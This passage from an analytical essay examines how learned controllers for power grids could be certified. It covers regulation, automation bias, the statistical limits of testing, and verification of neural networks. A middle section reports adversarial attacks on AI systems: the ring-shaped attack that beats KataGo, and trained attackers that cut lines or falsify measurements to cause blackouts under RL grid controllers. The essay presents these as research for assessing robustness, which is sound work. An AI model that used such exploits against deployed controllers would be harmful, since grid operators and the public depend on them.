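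Many grid tools will escape these duties. The amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only assists users or optimises performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the duties also apply only if the company using the system is an officially designated critical entity. Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private grid company could therefore install a learned controller in November 2027 and run it for years outside the Act, though retraining it might count as a significant change.

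In the electricity examples on its *Critical Infrastructure* page, the European Commission classes a tool that detects anomalies as high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not if it flags them for a human operator to check. A tool that warns the control centre of an approaching outage is not high-risk either. Companies would probably struggle to tell these uses apart reliably. Forecasts of grid imbalance are also exempt, even though the Commission accepts that a faulty one could affect grid stability.

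The exemption for advice makes sense if operators actually check the advice. If they approve whatever the tool recommends, the tool has a controller's influence without a controller's legal duties, including the duty on automation bias.

### North American standards and the joint guidance

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for grids in the United States and much of Canada, which apply to the company that runs the grid, whatever software it uses. Certified operators must staff the control-room positions that direct the grid in real time, and the company must assess the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. These rules keep a qualified person in charge, but they do not specify how good a neural network's advice has to be before that person may follow it.

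The joint guidance from CISA and its partners deals with AI directly but is voluntary. The agencies advise companies to limit AI control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control settings, they want companies to define when a person must step in and set thresholds for returning the equipment to conventional control. They also want companies to test the system on separate equipment first, then in hardware-in-the-loop tests, before connecting it to a working plant.

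The guidance includes a hypothetical example of a company considering AI for generator maintenance. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but requires only that false alarms, which can wear operators out, be "rare".

| Rules | Tests | Proof | Human oversight | Fallback | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Required | Recommended at upper levels | Little detail | Depends on the design | Set for each safety level |
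| ISO/IEC technical report (2024) | Advised, with statistics | Not required | Treated as one risk factor | Non-AI backup or supervisor advised | None set |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required | Not required | Required | Suggested | None set |
| NERC standards | None specific to AI | Not required | Certified operators required | Backup for a lost control centre | None set for controllers |
| Joint guidance (2025) | Advised, in stages | Not required | Advised | Advised | None set |

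### Approving advice by habit

Human review adds safety only if the reviewer can recognise bad advice, and experiments suggest that people often can't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

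*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) reports an older experiment that is closer to control-room work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Students with a computer aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without one noticed 97% of those events. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

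The results for students and radiologists may not apply to grid dispatchers, who train for years and often work in teams. Dispatchers would also see far fewer wrong suggestions than 12 in 40, which could make them less watchful. If the figure for very experienced radiologists did apply, and an adviser made one dangerous recommendation in 1,000, about one in 1,850 of all its recommendations would be dangerous and still get past the dispatcher. That is a useful improvement, but it would not make a poorly tested adviser safe.

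Operators would soon learn to dismiss warnings from a tool that raises too many false alarms. Suppose a tool checks the grid every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and real trouble is developing at ten of those checks. If it raises a false alarm at 1% of the others, the control room receives about 1,050 false warnings a year and at most ten true ones. The joint guidance accordingly tells companies to compare a tool's false alarms with the number of real events.

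If dispatchers accept 99% of an AI adviser's recommendations, the adviser may be excellent or the dispatchers may have stopped checking. A company could find out by planting faulty recommendations in its training simulator and counting how many the dispatchers reject. Airports already do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. If dispatchers reject almost none of the planted errors, the adviser is in effect a controller, and the company should ask for the same evidence of safety that it would require of a controller.

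Better tools can make the review more than a formality. In the arrangement Tjhay and colleagues describe, the dispatcher sees each recommendation with its predicted effect and the AI's confidence in it, and can accept it, ask for an explanation, or look for another action with an ordinary power-flow simulator. The simulator is probably the most valuable part, because it does not depend on the AI. The confidence figure is weaker evidence, since neural networks are sometimes confidently wrong, according to the text from the Bureau of Indian Standards. TenneT's tool goes further and recomputes every proposed schedule in the operator's usual simulator before anyone chooses one.

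Review also depends on skills that people lose if they rarely use them. The joint guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may forget how to run equipment by hand, which would leave them less able to take over when the AI fails. It recommends training people to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate voltage readings.

AI advice can cause problems even when people review it well. RAND's researchers ran thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators, gradually giving more of them AI. Performance was good at first but declined once enough operators had AI. Those with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand their neighbours' moves. RAND's account gives no figures for the decline, so it is unclear how serious the effect would be, but checking a single operator's recommendations one at a time would not reveal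 it.

### Separating fast decisions from slow ones

A rule requiring human approval for every action would keep learned systems out of frequency control and most voltage control, which happen too fast for a dispatcher to approve each action. The final stage of the Iberian blackout, for example, took less than a minute.

Supporters of the advisory position can accept that. Conventional controls already handle the fast decisions, and people can keep making the slow ones, including switching plans, maintenance outages and the purchase of reserves. People usually have time to review those decisions if they make a mistake.

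The difficult cases lie between the two, where decisions come every few minutes. A person can review any one of them but may not have time to review them all. A system that makes a recommendation every five minutes makes 288 a day, which would take a dispatcher 9.6 hours to review at two minutes each. Something similar happened at Swissgrid and in Google's data centres, where staff found an advisory version too much work and the companies then let the system act by itself. Human review can therefore end because of the workload, even if no one has shown that it is unnecessary.

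People can get around this by approving a setting in advance instead of each action. Suppose a battery's conventional controller is set to supply 50 megawatts for every 0.1 hertz that the frequency falls below normal. A learned system recommends raising this to 80 megawatts for a windy night with few large generators running. In the afternoon, an engineer simulates the loss of each large power station with the new setting, then approves it. If a station fails at 3 a.m., the battery responds in a fraction of a second according to a rule that a person has read and tested.

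This keeps the neural network out of the fast loop, but its recommendation still affects how the grid behaves in that loop. If 80 is too high, a small delay in measuring the frequency could make the battery overcorrect and start an oscillation before anyone had time to withdraw the approval. The reliability of the engineer's approval therefore depends on the quality of the simulations behind it.

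## How low a failure rate passed tests can support

Suppose a learned controller has run for T years, on a grid or in a simulator, without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the probability of a clean record is

e^(−λT).

The higher the rate, the less likely the clean record. At 95% confidence, engineers reject every rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies e^(−λT) = 0.05, so

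λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T.

After ten failure-free years, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 a year, which still allows a dangerous failure every 3.3 years on average. Supporting Dalrymple's example target of 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 failure-free years. If one failure occurs during the test, the total rises to about 47,000 years.

The same rule applies to separate test runs, with the number of runs in place of T. Even if the controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* had completed all 208 hidden weeks of the 2026 competition, the result would have supported only a claim that it fails in fewer than 1.4% of weeks, or about one in 70.

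Stronger reliability claims require more testing. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) considers protection software, which acts only when a plant gets into trouble. Each such occasion is called a demand. Engineers need about 4,600 failure-free demands to be 99% confident that the software fails on at most 1 in 1,000, and 46,000 for 1 in 10,000. The original requirement for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was 1 in 10,000. After intensive testing and analysis, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000. One weakness in the evidence was that the tests were not a statistically representative sample of real demands.

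Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem another way. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A controller that has run for some time without a failure therefore has an even chance of running that long again without one. After two years without a failure, its chance of another 20 is only 1 in 11.

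As the earlier example of 1,000 devices showed, even 1 in 10,000 a year may be too weak a target for equipment installed in large numbers. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, calculate the probability of completing a whole service life without a failure. If each use fails with probability θ, the probability that T uses all succeed is (1 − θ)ᵀ. At 1 in 10,000 a year, 1,000 devices running for 30 years, or 30,000 device-years, would have only about a 5% chance of no dangerous failure.

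### Why fixing faults does not shorten the test

Aviation has stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran one unit, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

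Developers normally fix each fault as they find it, but predicting the final failure rate from the resulting trend can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, extrapolated such a trend using data from an earlier experiment. Over six versions of a program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued and the program received ten inputs a second, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

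The trend slows because testers find the frequent faults early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing one improves the failure rate only slightly. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in some 5,000 years of use.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the record from before the fix gives no evidence about that. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free time since the last change. Retraining may change a network's response to any input, so under this rule a retrained network is a new system, and its 30,000 failure-free years must be counted again from zero.

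The developer could point to the good record of earlier networks from the same training method. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier products met the target, and the observer had no prior opinion of the method, the next one will meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If all ten earlier networks met the target, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing it. This calculation assumes that the new network resembles the old ones, and they know of no convincing way to measure such similarity in software.

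### Thirty thousand years in four months

Supporters of testing reply, with good reason, that a simulator can run much faster than the grid. If 100 machines each simulate at 1,000 times real speed, they cover 100,000 years of operation in a year, and 30,000 years in under four months.

Butler and Finelli accept that a system can be tested faster than it operates if its inputs arrive slowly. If a system receives one input an hour and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing on one machine would take about 32 years to show a failure at the aviation rate. With one input a day, it would take 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, but a grid controller that chooses switching actions or generator settings may decide only every five minutes.

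For these slow tasks, 1,000 times real speed is a modest assumption, since the rollout controller ran at about 7,200 times. *PowerZooJax* reports 53,724 half-hour steps a second on one workstation for a transmission grid with 118 buses. At that speed, simulating 30,000 years takes 2.7 hours, although the simulation uses simplified equations for power flow. Fast controls that need hardware-in-the-loop tests gain much less, and 20 test rigs would need 1,500 years to cover the same 30,000.

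For slow decisions, the main obstacle is therefore making simulated years good evidence about real ones, not computing time. If engineers replay ten historical years 3,000 times with small random changes, they get 30,000 simulated years but little more information about rare weather than the original ten contained. The simulator also has to include the ways a grid can fail. A simulator in which high voltage never disconnects a generator could run for a million years without producing anything like the Iberian blackout.

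Even with correct physics, conditions in service may differ from those in the test, which is known as distribution shift. PowerZooJax measured its effect on two learned controllers. One, trained only to cut costs, had an overload rate of 36% in ordinary tests, 41% when demand was 15% higher, and 49% when line ratings were 85% of normal. For the other, trained to avoid violations, the rates were 6%, 9% and 16%. Both controllers fail too often to be put into service. Still, the lower line ratings more than doubled the safer one's failure rate, and a hot summer could partly reproduce them, since lines can carry less power in hot weather.

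A simple formula shows how sensitive a low failure rate is to such differences. Suppose the controller fails with probability p under test conditions, and no set of conditions is more than δ likelier in service than in the test. The failure probability in service is then at most

p + δ.

If passed tests support a failure rate p of at most 1 in 10,000, but the assumed probabilities of operating conditions are off by δ = 1%, the guarantee weakens to about 1 in 100. To keep it near 1 in 10,000, engineers would have to know those probabilities to within about 1 in 10,000, and ten or twenty years of weather and outage records are not enough to estimate them that precisely.

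### A floor that more tests cannot lower

Some conditions are missing from the test altogether. Let q be the probability that a year brings a kind of condition that nobody tested. If the controller fails with probability p in a year of tested conditions and r in a year with an untested one, its total failure probability is

(1 − q) × p + q × r.

More tests can show that p is small, but they provide no evidence about r. A guarantee that rests only on tests must therefore allow for r = 1, in which case the total cannot be less than q. Littlewood and Strigini recommend treating any assumption in a reliability calculation with the same caution, by supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false.

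For example, suppose an untested kind of condition arises about once in 50 years, so that q is 2%.

| Failure-free simulated years | Limit for tested conditions, per year | Guaranteed limit overall, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2.0001% |

Once a test covers 30,000 years, making it 100 times longer barely lowers the guaranteed limit, which stays about 200 times higher than the target of 1 in 10,000.

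The controller's real failure rate may be well below this limit. If it copes with nine out of ten new conditions, its failure rate from them is about 0.2% a year. Engineers can also reduce r without knowing what the new conditions will be, for instance with a relay that disconnects an overloaded line whatever the cause. But the evidence that r is low then comes from the relay's design and record, not from the controller's tests.

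To use the formula, engineers need a value for q, which seems impossible to get because it concerns things nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, offers a surprisingly simple answer. After n observations, the probability that the next one is of a new kind is approximately

q ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n.

To see why, imagine removing one observation from the record at random. If its kind was seen exactly once, the rest of the record contains no other observation of that kind. The share of observations whose kind was seen exactly once therefore indicates how often a new observation will be of a kind not seen before.

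Suppose an operator has recorded 400 serious disturbances in 20 years, and two of them were the only ones of their kind. The estimated chance that the next disturbance will be of a new kind is 2/400, or 0.5%. At 20 disturbances a year, the chance of at least one new kind in a given year is nearly 10%, much higher than the 2% in the table.

The estimate depends heavily on how people sort the events into kinds. Nearly every storm is familiar if "line lost in a storm" is one kind, but if the kind also includes the line, the hour and the solar output, almost every storm is new and q is close to 1. The right categories would group conditions that the controller handles in the same way, but the testers are still trying to find out which conditions those are.

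Small samples are another problem. If every kind of disturbance in the record has occurred at least twice, the estimate is zero, but 400 disturbances are too few to distinguish a q of zero from one of 1 in 10,000. The method also assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones. Twenty years of records from a grid with few batteries and data centres may give a low estimate just before many are added. Engineers cannot make up for the shortage of records by applying the formula to simulated years, because that would estimate how often the simulator produces something new, not how often the grid does.

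### Whether success carries over to nearby conditions

An engineer might object that most untested conditions closely resemble tested ones. For example, a bridge that holds 100 tonnes doesn't need to be tested with 80, and a controller that works at 31°C and 32°C should surely work at 31.5°C.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why this reasoning is unsafe for software. Digital systems do not respond smoothly to their inputs, so success with one input does not imply success with a similar one. Software also tends to fail when particular events coincide rather than when the load is too great. Building in a margin and testing beyond the normal load, as engineers usually do, therefore provides much less assurance.

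Neural networks are a partial exception, because the output of most networks changes continuously with the input, though it can change very steeply. Many grid controllers also choose the highest-scoring action from a list of thousands. If "do nothing" scores 0.501 and "open this line" scores 0.499, a tiny change in one measurement can reverse the choice. In a closed loop, the different action then changes every later state of the grid.

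Engineers can extend a test result to nearby inputs if they know the maximum rate at which the response changes. Suppose the voltage stays 0.01 pu inside its limit in one test, and they can prove that it changes by at most 0.002 pu per megawatt of demand. The test then covers every demand within 5 megawatts of the tested value. Proving this bound requires analysing the neural network's weights as well as the grid, so the argument is already partly a proof. With a thousand inputs, covering the whole operating domain this way would take far too many tests.

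### Other guarantees from a finite sample

Statisticians have developed more flexible methods than counting failure-free years. *Conformal prediction* gives a limit for the next result without assuming that the results follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. Suppose engineers record the highest line loading on each of 99 test days and want a limit that the next day will exceed with a probability of at most 5%. They sort the results and take the 95th smallest. In general, for n results and a permitted error of α, they take the result with rank

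k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the new day is interchangeable with the 99 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the top five, and so above the limit. The rank k cannot be higher than n, so the sample must contain at least 1/α − 1 days, which is 19 days for an error of 5%.

The assumption that days are interchangeable is hard to meet. A limit calculated from spring days is not valid for August, and a limit calculated for one version of the controller does not apply after retraining. The 5% is also an average over all days. If heatwaves make up 5% of days, the limit could fail in every heatwave and hold on every other day without violating the guarantee.

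The *scenario approach* allows engineers to use the same cases to design something and to certify it. They draw N random scenarios and choose the cheapest settings that keep the grid within its limits in all of them. The problem has to be convex, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable settings is also acceptable. If there are d settings to choose, the probability that the finished design violates the limits in more than a fraction ε of future cases is at most

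β = the sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. With a single setting, such as the amount of generation to hold in reserve, only (1 − ε)ᴺ remains, and the formula gives the same result as the 3/T rule. Each further setting lets the design fit the sample more closely, so the engineers need more scenarios. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, they need about 300 scenarios with one setting and about 1,570 with ten.

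This formula cannot certify a neural network, because a network can have millions of weights and its training is not convex. It is better suited to the few parameters set around a network, such as the margins in a safety filter. It also assumes that the scenarios are drawn independently from the conditions the equipment will meet in service.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* takes account of evidence from before the test. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior, which is a judgement of how likely each possible failure rate is before testing. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone can claim a median of a million hours to failure after only 1,000 hours of testing only if they almost believed that figure beforehand. The conservative method requires only part of a prior and fills in the rest as unfavourably as possible.

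Suppose assessors believe with probability w that the controller has no dangerous fault at all, and want to show that its failure rate is at most p a year. The least favourable assumption puts the remaining probability just above p, where an unacceptable controller has the best chance of passing the test. After n failure-free years, their confidence in the claim is at least

w / (w + (1 − w) × (1 − p)ⁿ).

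If w is zero, the result is zero no matter how long the test runs, so this method always needs some outside evidence. Raising w from 50% to 90% reduces the testing needed for 95% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from about 29,400 years to about 7,500 years.

A w of 90% is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini find such confidence plausible for a very simple program that engineers have checked thoroughly, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and for some narrow properties that developers have formally proved. A relay or a small filter might qualify, but a neural network with thousands of weights and without such a proof would not.

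The table compares what each method needs to support a figure of 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Method | Years of test data | Assumption about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free testing, 95% confidence | 30,000 | Failures occur at the same rate as in the test |
| Conformal prediction | 9,999 | The next year is interchangeable with the test years |
| Scenario approach, 10 settings, 95% confidence | 157,000 | Future years follow the distribution that produced the scenarios |
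| Conservative Bayesian inference, w = 90%, 95% confidence | 7,500 | Same rate as in the test, and w is justified |

Conformal prediction needs fewer years than failure-free testing partly because its guarantee is weaker. Its probability is an average over all the samples the engineers might have drawn, so it gives less protection against an unusually lucky sample than the 95% confidence level does. None of the four methods removes the floor q, because each assumes that the future resembles the sample.

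Littlewood describes a way to claim a much lower failure rate by combining tests with proof. Suppose tests show that a complex main system fails in at most 1 in 10,000 demands, and experts are 99% sure that a simple backup is perfect. Even if an imperfect backup failed every time the main system did, the two would fail together with a probability of at most

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million.

The calculation assumes that the backup is no more likely to be flawed in cases where the main system fails. This assumption could be wrong if engineers used the same faulty grid model to test the learned controller and to design its backup.

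### When somebody searches for the failure

A low failure rate under random conditions does not rule out a failure that somebody can cause at will. The clearest example is KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, which learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself.

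One program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength, though even human amateurs can beat that program. It gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group, a danger KataGo fails to detect. KataGo still lost 72% of the time when it examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several top programs.

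KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the original attacker never beat a defended version, but won 92% of games against it after they trained the attacker further. The developers added more positions, but a new attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply.

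Tseng and colleagues also put a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and retraining. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. They then trained a new attacker, with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, and it won 81% of games at a moderate search depth. It used another variant of the ring attack, which to a human player looks much like the earlier ones. The nine rounds had fixed particular examples of the weakness without removing the weakness itself.

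These win rates do not estimate how often a controller would fail in ordinary service, because the weather does not search for a controller's weak points. A random sample of normal games would have given KataGo an excellent record, and that record would have been accurate until people learned the trick and started using it against KataGo. A hacker could likewise make a grid controller's test record misleading by creating a condition that would otherwise occur once in a million years.

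Learned grid controllers have failed under much simpler attacks. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, tested winning controllers from two 2020 grid competitions. Their attacker could disconnect at most one line every 50 steps, chosen from about a sixth of the lines, none of which would cause an immediate blackout if lost.

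| Controller | Average steps before blackout, no attack | Random line cuts | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the NeurIPS 2020 competition | 864 (the maximum) | 104 | 7 |
| Winner of the WCCI 2020 competition | 738 | 55 | 35 |

In most runs, the learned attacker caused a blackout by cutting a single line. The N-1 rule requires a grid to withstand the loss of a single line, so this is a more serious failure than losing to a strange strategy in Go. Pan and colleagues did not show that a better controller could have prevented the blackouts, so some may have been unavoidable. The random cuts were also far more frequent than line failures on a real grid.

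Scores in ordinary tests poorly predicted which controller would better withstand an attack. The WCCI winner lasted 790 steps in one undisturbed test, while the third-placed controller lasted 451. Against an attacker trained on the winner, the winner lasted 18 steps and the third-placed controller 98. The attack also worked on the third-placed controller, which the attacker had not been trained on, so keeping a controller's weights secret may not protect it.

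False measurements can be as harmful as lost lines. Tjhay and colleagues found that a learned controller on a 14-bus grid mostly kept more than 90% of its normal survival time and reward under random measurement errors. Both fell below 30% of normal when an attacker had learned which measurements to alter and when. An operator who tested only random errors would have concluded that the controller was robust.

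The failures that testers find also depend on the score they use to search for them. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) compares two ways of distorting the inputs to a learned voltage controller on a 123-bus network. One lowered the controller's average reward more, but the other caused substantially more voltage violations. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) gives a related reason not to search by reward: a well-trained agent's reward stays high almost everywhere. Its method tries the more difficult tasks first, and it cut testing effort by over half compared with random tests. Random tests can still work well on simple tasks, but *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) found them less effective when there were many more possible situations to search, as on a large grid.

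Training against an attacker helps a controller last longer under attack, but it still fails often. Pan and colleagues retrained the WCCI winner while their learned attacker cut power lines. The retrained controller completed all 864 steps in every test without attacks. Under attack, its average rose from 46 steps to 333, but runs still usually ended in a blackout before the halfway point.

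## Whether proof can cover the neural networks built for grids

A verifier uses a network's weights, rather than test runs, to calculate the largest error the network could make anywhere in the operating domain. For small networks, this calculation can be exact. For networks that serve large grids, the calculated error has so far been much higher than any seen in tests, and often too high to prove that the network keeps the grid within its limits.

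Most of the networks in this work use a simple kind of neuron, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the sum z if it is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

A ReLU neuron's output is linear in its input as long as the neuron stays on or stays off. A network of ReLUs is therefore made of flat pieces, and most of the work of verification comes from the kinks where they meet.

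### A spike that tests can miss

Suppose a network with one input, x, sets a generator's output. The input runs from 0 to 1, and the network's error in thousands of megawatts is

e(x) = 50 × [ReLU(x − 0.500) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.501) + ReLU(x − 0.502)].

Below x = 0.500, all three neurons (A, B and C, in order) are off and the error is zero. A then switches on, and the error rises to 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, or 50 MW, at x = 0.501. B switches on there, and the error falls back to zero at x = 0.502. Above that, C is also on and the three terms cancel, so the error stays at zero.

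If engineers allow an error of 20 MW, the network breaks the limit only between 0.5004 and 0.5016, which is 0.12% of the range. The chance that 1,000 uniformly random tests all miss it is

(1 − 0.0012)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 30%.

A few thousand more tests would almost certainly find this spike. But if the network had three inputs and the spike were this narrow in each, it would fill less than two billionths of the domain.

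### One yes-or-no variable per neuron

The exact method rewrites each neuron as a set of linear conditions. Let y be the neuron's output, let l and u be the lowest and highest values that z can take, and let b be a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The conditions are

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u × b,  y ≤ z − l × (1 − b).

When b is 0, the third condition forces y to 0. When b is 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal z. For neuron A, z ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so l is −0.5 and u is 0.5.

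Once every neuron is in this form, finding the worst error becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem that grid companies already solve when they decide which power stations to start. In the example, a solver would find the worst error, 50 MW at x = 0.501, and prove that no other input gives a larger one.

The difficulty is the number of on-off combinations. Three neurons have eight, of which only four can occur here, but a network with 150 neurons has more than 10⁴⁵. Solvers can rule out huge groups of combinations at once, but nobody can be sure in advance that they will finish. A solver that stops early still gives a range for the worst-case error, from the largest error it found at a real input to an upper bound on the error for any input.

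### Cheaper bounds

Interval bounds are much faster to calculate. Over the whole range of x, neuron A's output lies between 0 and 0.5, B's between 0 and 0.499, and C's between 0 and 0.498. The error is highest when A and C are at their maximum and B is at zero:

50 × (0.5 − 0 + 0.498) = 49.9, or 49,900 MW.

That is almost 1,000 times the true maximum. A and C reach those values only when x is 1, but B is zero only when x is 0.501 or less. The calculation treats the neurons as independent even though all three receive the same x.

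Linear bounds keep x in the formula. The best-known method, CROWN, encloses each undecided neuron between two straight lines, as Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, explain. The upper line joins the neuron's two end values, which gives 0.5x for A and 0.498x for C. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1, so for B it is α × (x − 0.501). Putting these together,

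e(x) ≤ 50 × [0.998x − 2α × (x − 0.501)].

With α at 0, the bound is highest at x = 1, where it is again 49,900 MW. With α at 0.499, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 25,000 MW everywhere. An extension called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes automatically. In this example it would halve the bound, but the result would still be 500 times too high.

### Splitting the problem

Branch-and-bound closes the rest of the gap. The verifier picks an undecided neuron, considers the "on" and "off" cases separately, and calculates new bounds for each.

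Suppose it picks B. If B is off, x is at most 0.501, so C is off too and A's output cannot exceed 0.001. The error is then at most 50 MW. If B is on, x is at least 0.501 and A must also be on. The formula simplifies to

e(x) = 50 × [0.502 − x + ReLU(x − 0.502)],

and with CROWN's upper line for C this is again at most 50 MW. The network really does reach 50 MW at x = 0.501, so the bound is now exact.

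Splitting the input range at all three kinks gives the same answer. The error is a straight line on each of the four pieces, so its maximum must be at an end of one of them. Even with this split, interval bounds would allow an error of up to 49,800 MW between 0.502 and 1, where the actual error is zero.

A verifier stops when it has proved the limit in every branch, when it finds an input that breaks the limit, or when it runs out of time. It would return x = 0.501 as a counterexample if the limit were 20 MW, and a proof after one split if the limit were 60 MW. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown", and the network may still be safe.

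Splitting on neurons matters more when a network has many inputs. One network described below has 1,006, and halving the range of each input once would produce about 10³⁰³ boxes, far more than any computer could check. Its 750 neurons also have too many combinations to check one by one, but good bounds can settle many neurons without a split.

### Worst cases on a simplified grid

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, were the first to calculate worst cases of this kind for neural networks that choose generator settings. They used a simplified form of optimal power flow that holds every voltage constant and uses only linear equations, so the exact method could handle both the neural network and the grid. Each demand could vary separately between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid, they solved 100,000 random cases and used 80,000 of them to train five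 neural networks, each with three layers of 50 neurons.

The table gives averages over the five networks, in megawatts. The sampled figures are the largest violations in all 100,000 cases.

| Grid | Generator limit, sampled | Generator limit, worst case | Line limit, sampled | Line limit, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 149 | 998 | 15.6 | 511 |
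| 300 buses | 475 | 3,659 | 693 | 3,449 |

On the smallest grid, which has only three demands, sampling almost found the worst case. On the 118-bus grid, sampling missed most of the worst-case violation. The worst generator violation on that grid was 998 MW, nearly a quarter of its maximum demand, while the average over the test cases was about 8 MW. The result for the 57-bus grid was better, with a certificate that no demand in the domain leads to a line overload.

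The calculation also shows that the worst cases were at the edges of the demand range, where a network has training examples on only one side. When Venzke and colleagues cut 8 percentage points from each end of the range, every worst-case figure they plotted for the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids fell to less than a fifth of its original value. Engineers can therefore reduce the worst cases by training a network on a wider range than they intend to use. In about half of the networks, the worst generator violation was at the generator that makes up any difference between total supply and demand, because the errors of all the other predictions add up there.

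These worst cases may be underestimates, because Venzke and colleagues kept the problems small by assuming that any neuron that stayed on, or stayed off, in all 100,000 samples would always do so. This assumption fixed 56.5% of the neurons. If an untested demand would switch one of them, the calculation leaves that demand out. The 57-bus certificate has the same weakness. A verifier can avoid it by fixing a neuron only after proving, with bounds, that it cannot switch.

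Tightening the bounds on the neurons and finding the worst violations took a laptop about five minutes on average. Working out how far the network's settings could be from the cheapest safe ones was harder. For the 162- and 300-bus grids, the solver had not solved this problem after three hours.

### The full equations

On a real grid, power is the product of voltage and current, and voltages vary. Including those products in the exact method turns the linear program into a quadratic one, which is much harder to solve. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) cites an earlier attempt on a 39-bus grid in which the solver had not determined the worst line overload after five hours.

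General-purpose verifiers are poorly suited to power grids. Most are designed to check tiny changes around a single input, such as slightly altered pixels in a photograph, but a grid operator wants a guarantee for the whole range of demand. The tools also give only a yes-or-no result, when the operator needs to know how large the worst error is.

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis instead replace the quadratic problem with an easier one that gives an upper bound, then add back the constraints that its solution breaks most severely. In one example on a 14-bus grid, adding only 32 of the 158,404 available constraints, eight at a time, also stopped the solution from breaking about 2,500 others. On grids of up to 200 buses, the resulting bounds ranged from slightly worse to orders of magnitude better than those a leading commercial solver found in the same computing time.

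The networks in these tests were small, with 25 to 100 neurons, and they estimated power flows from voltages but did not choose any settings. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis compared the speed of the methods and did not settle whether the bounds were tight enough for practical use.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

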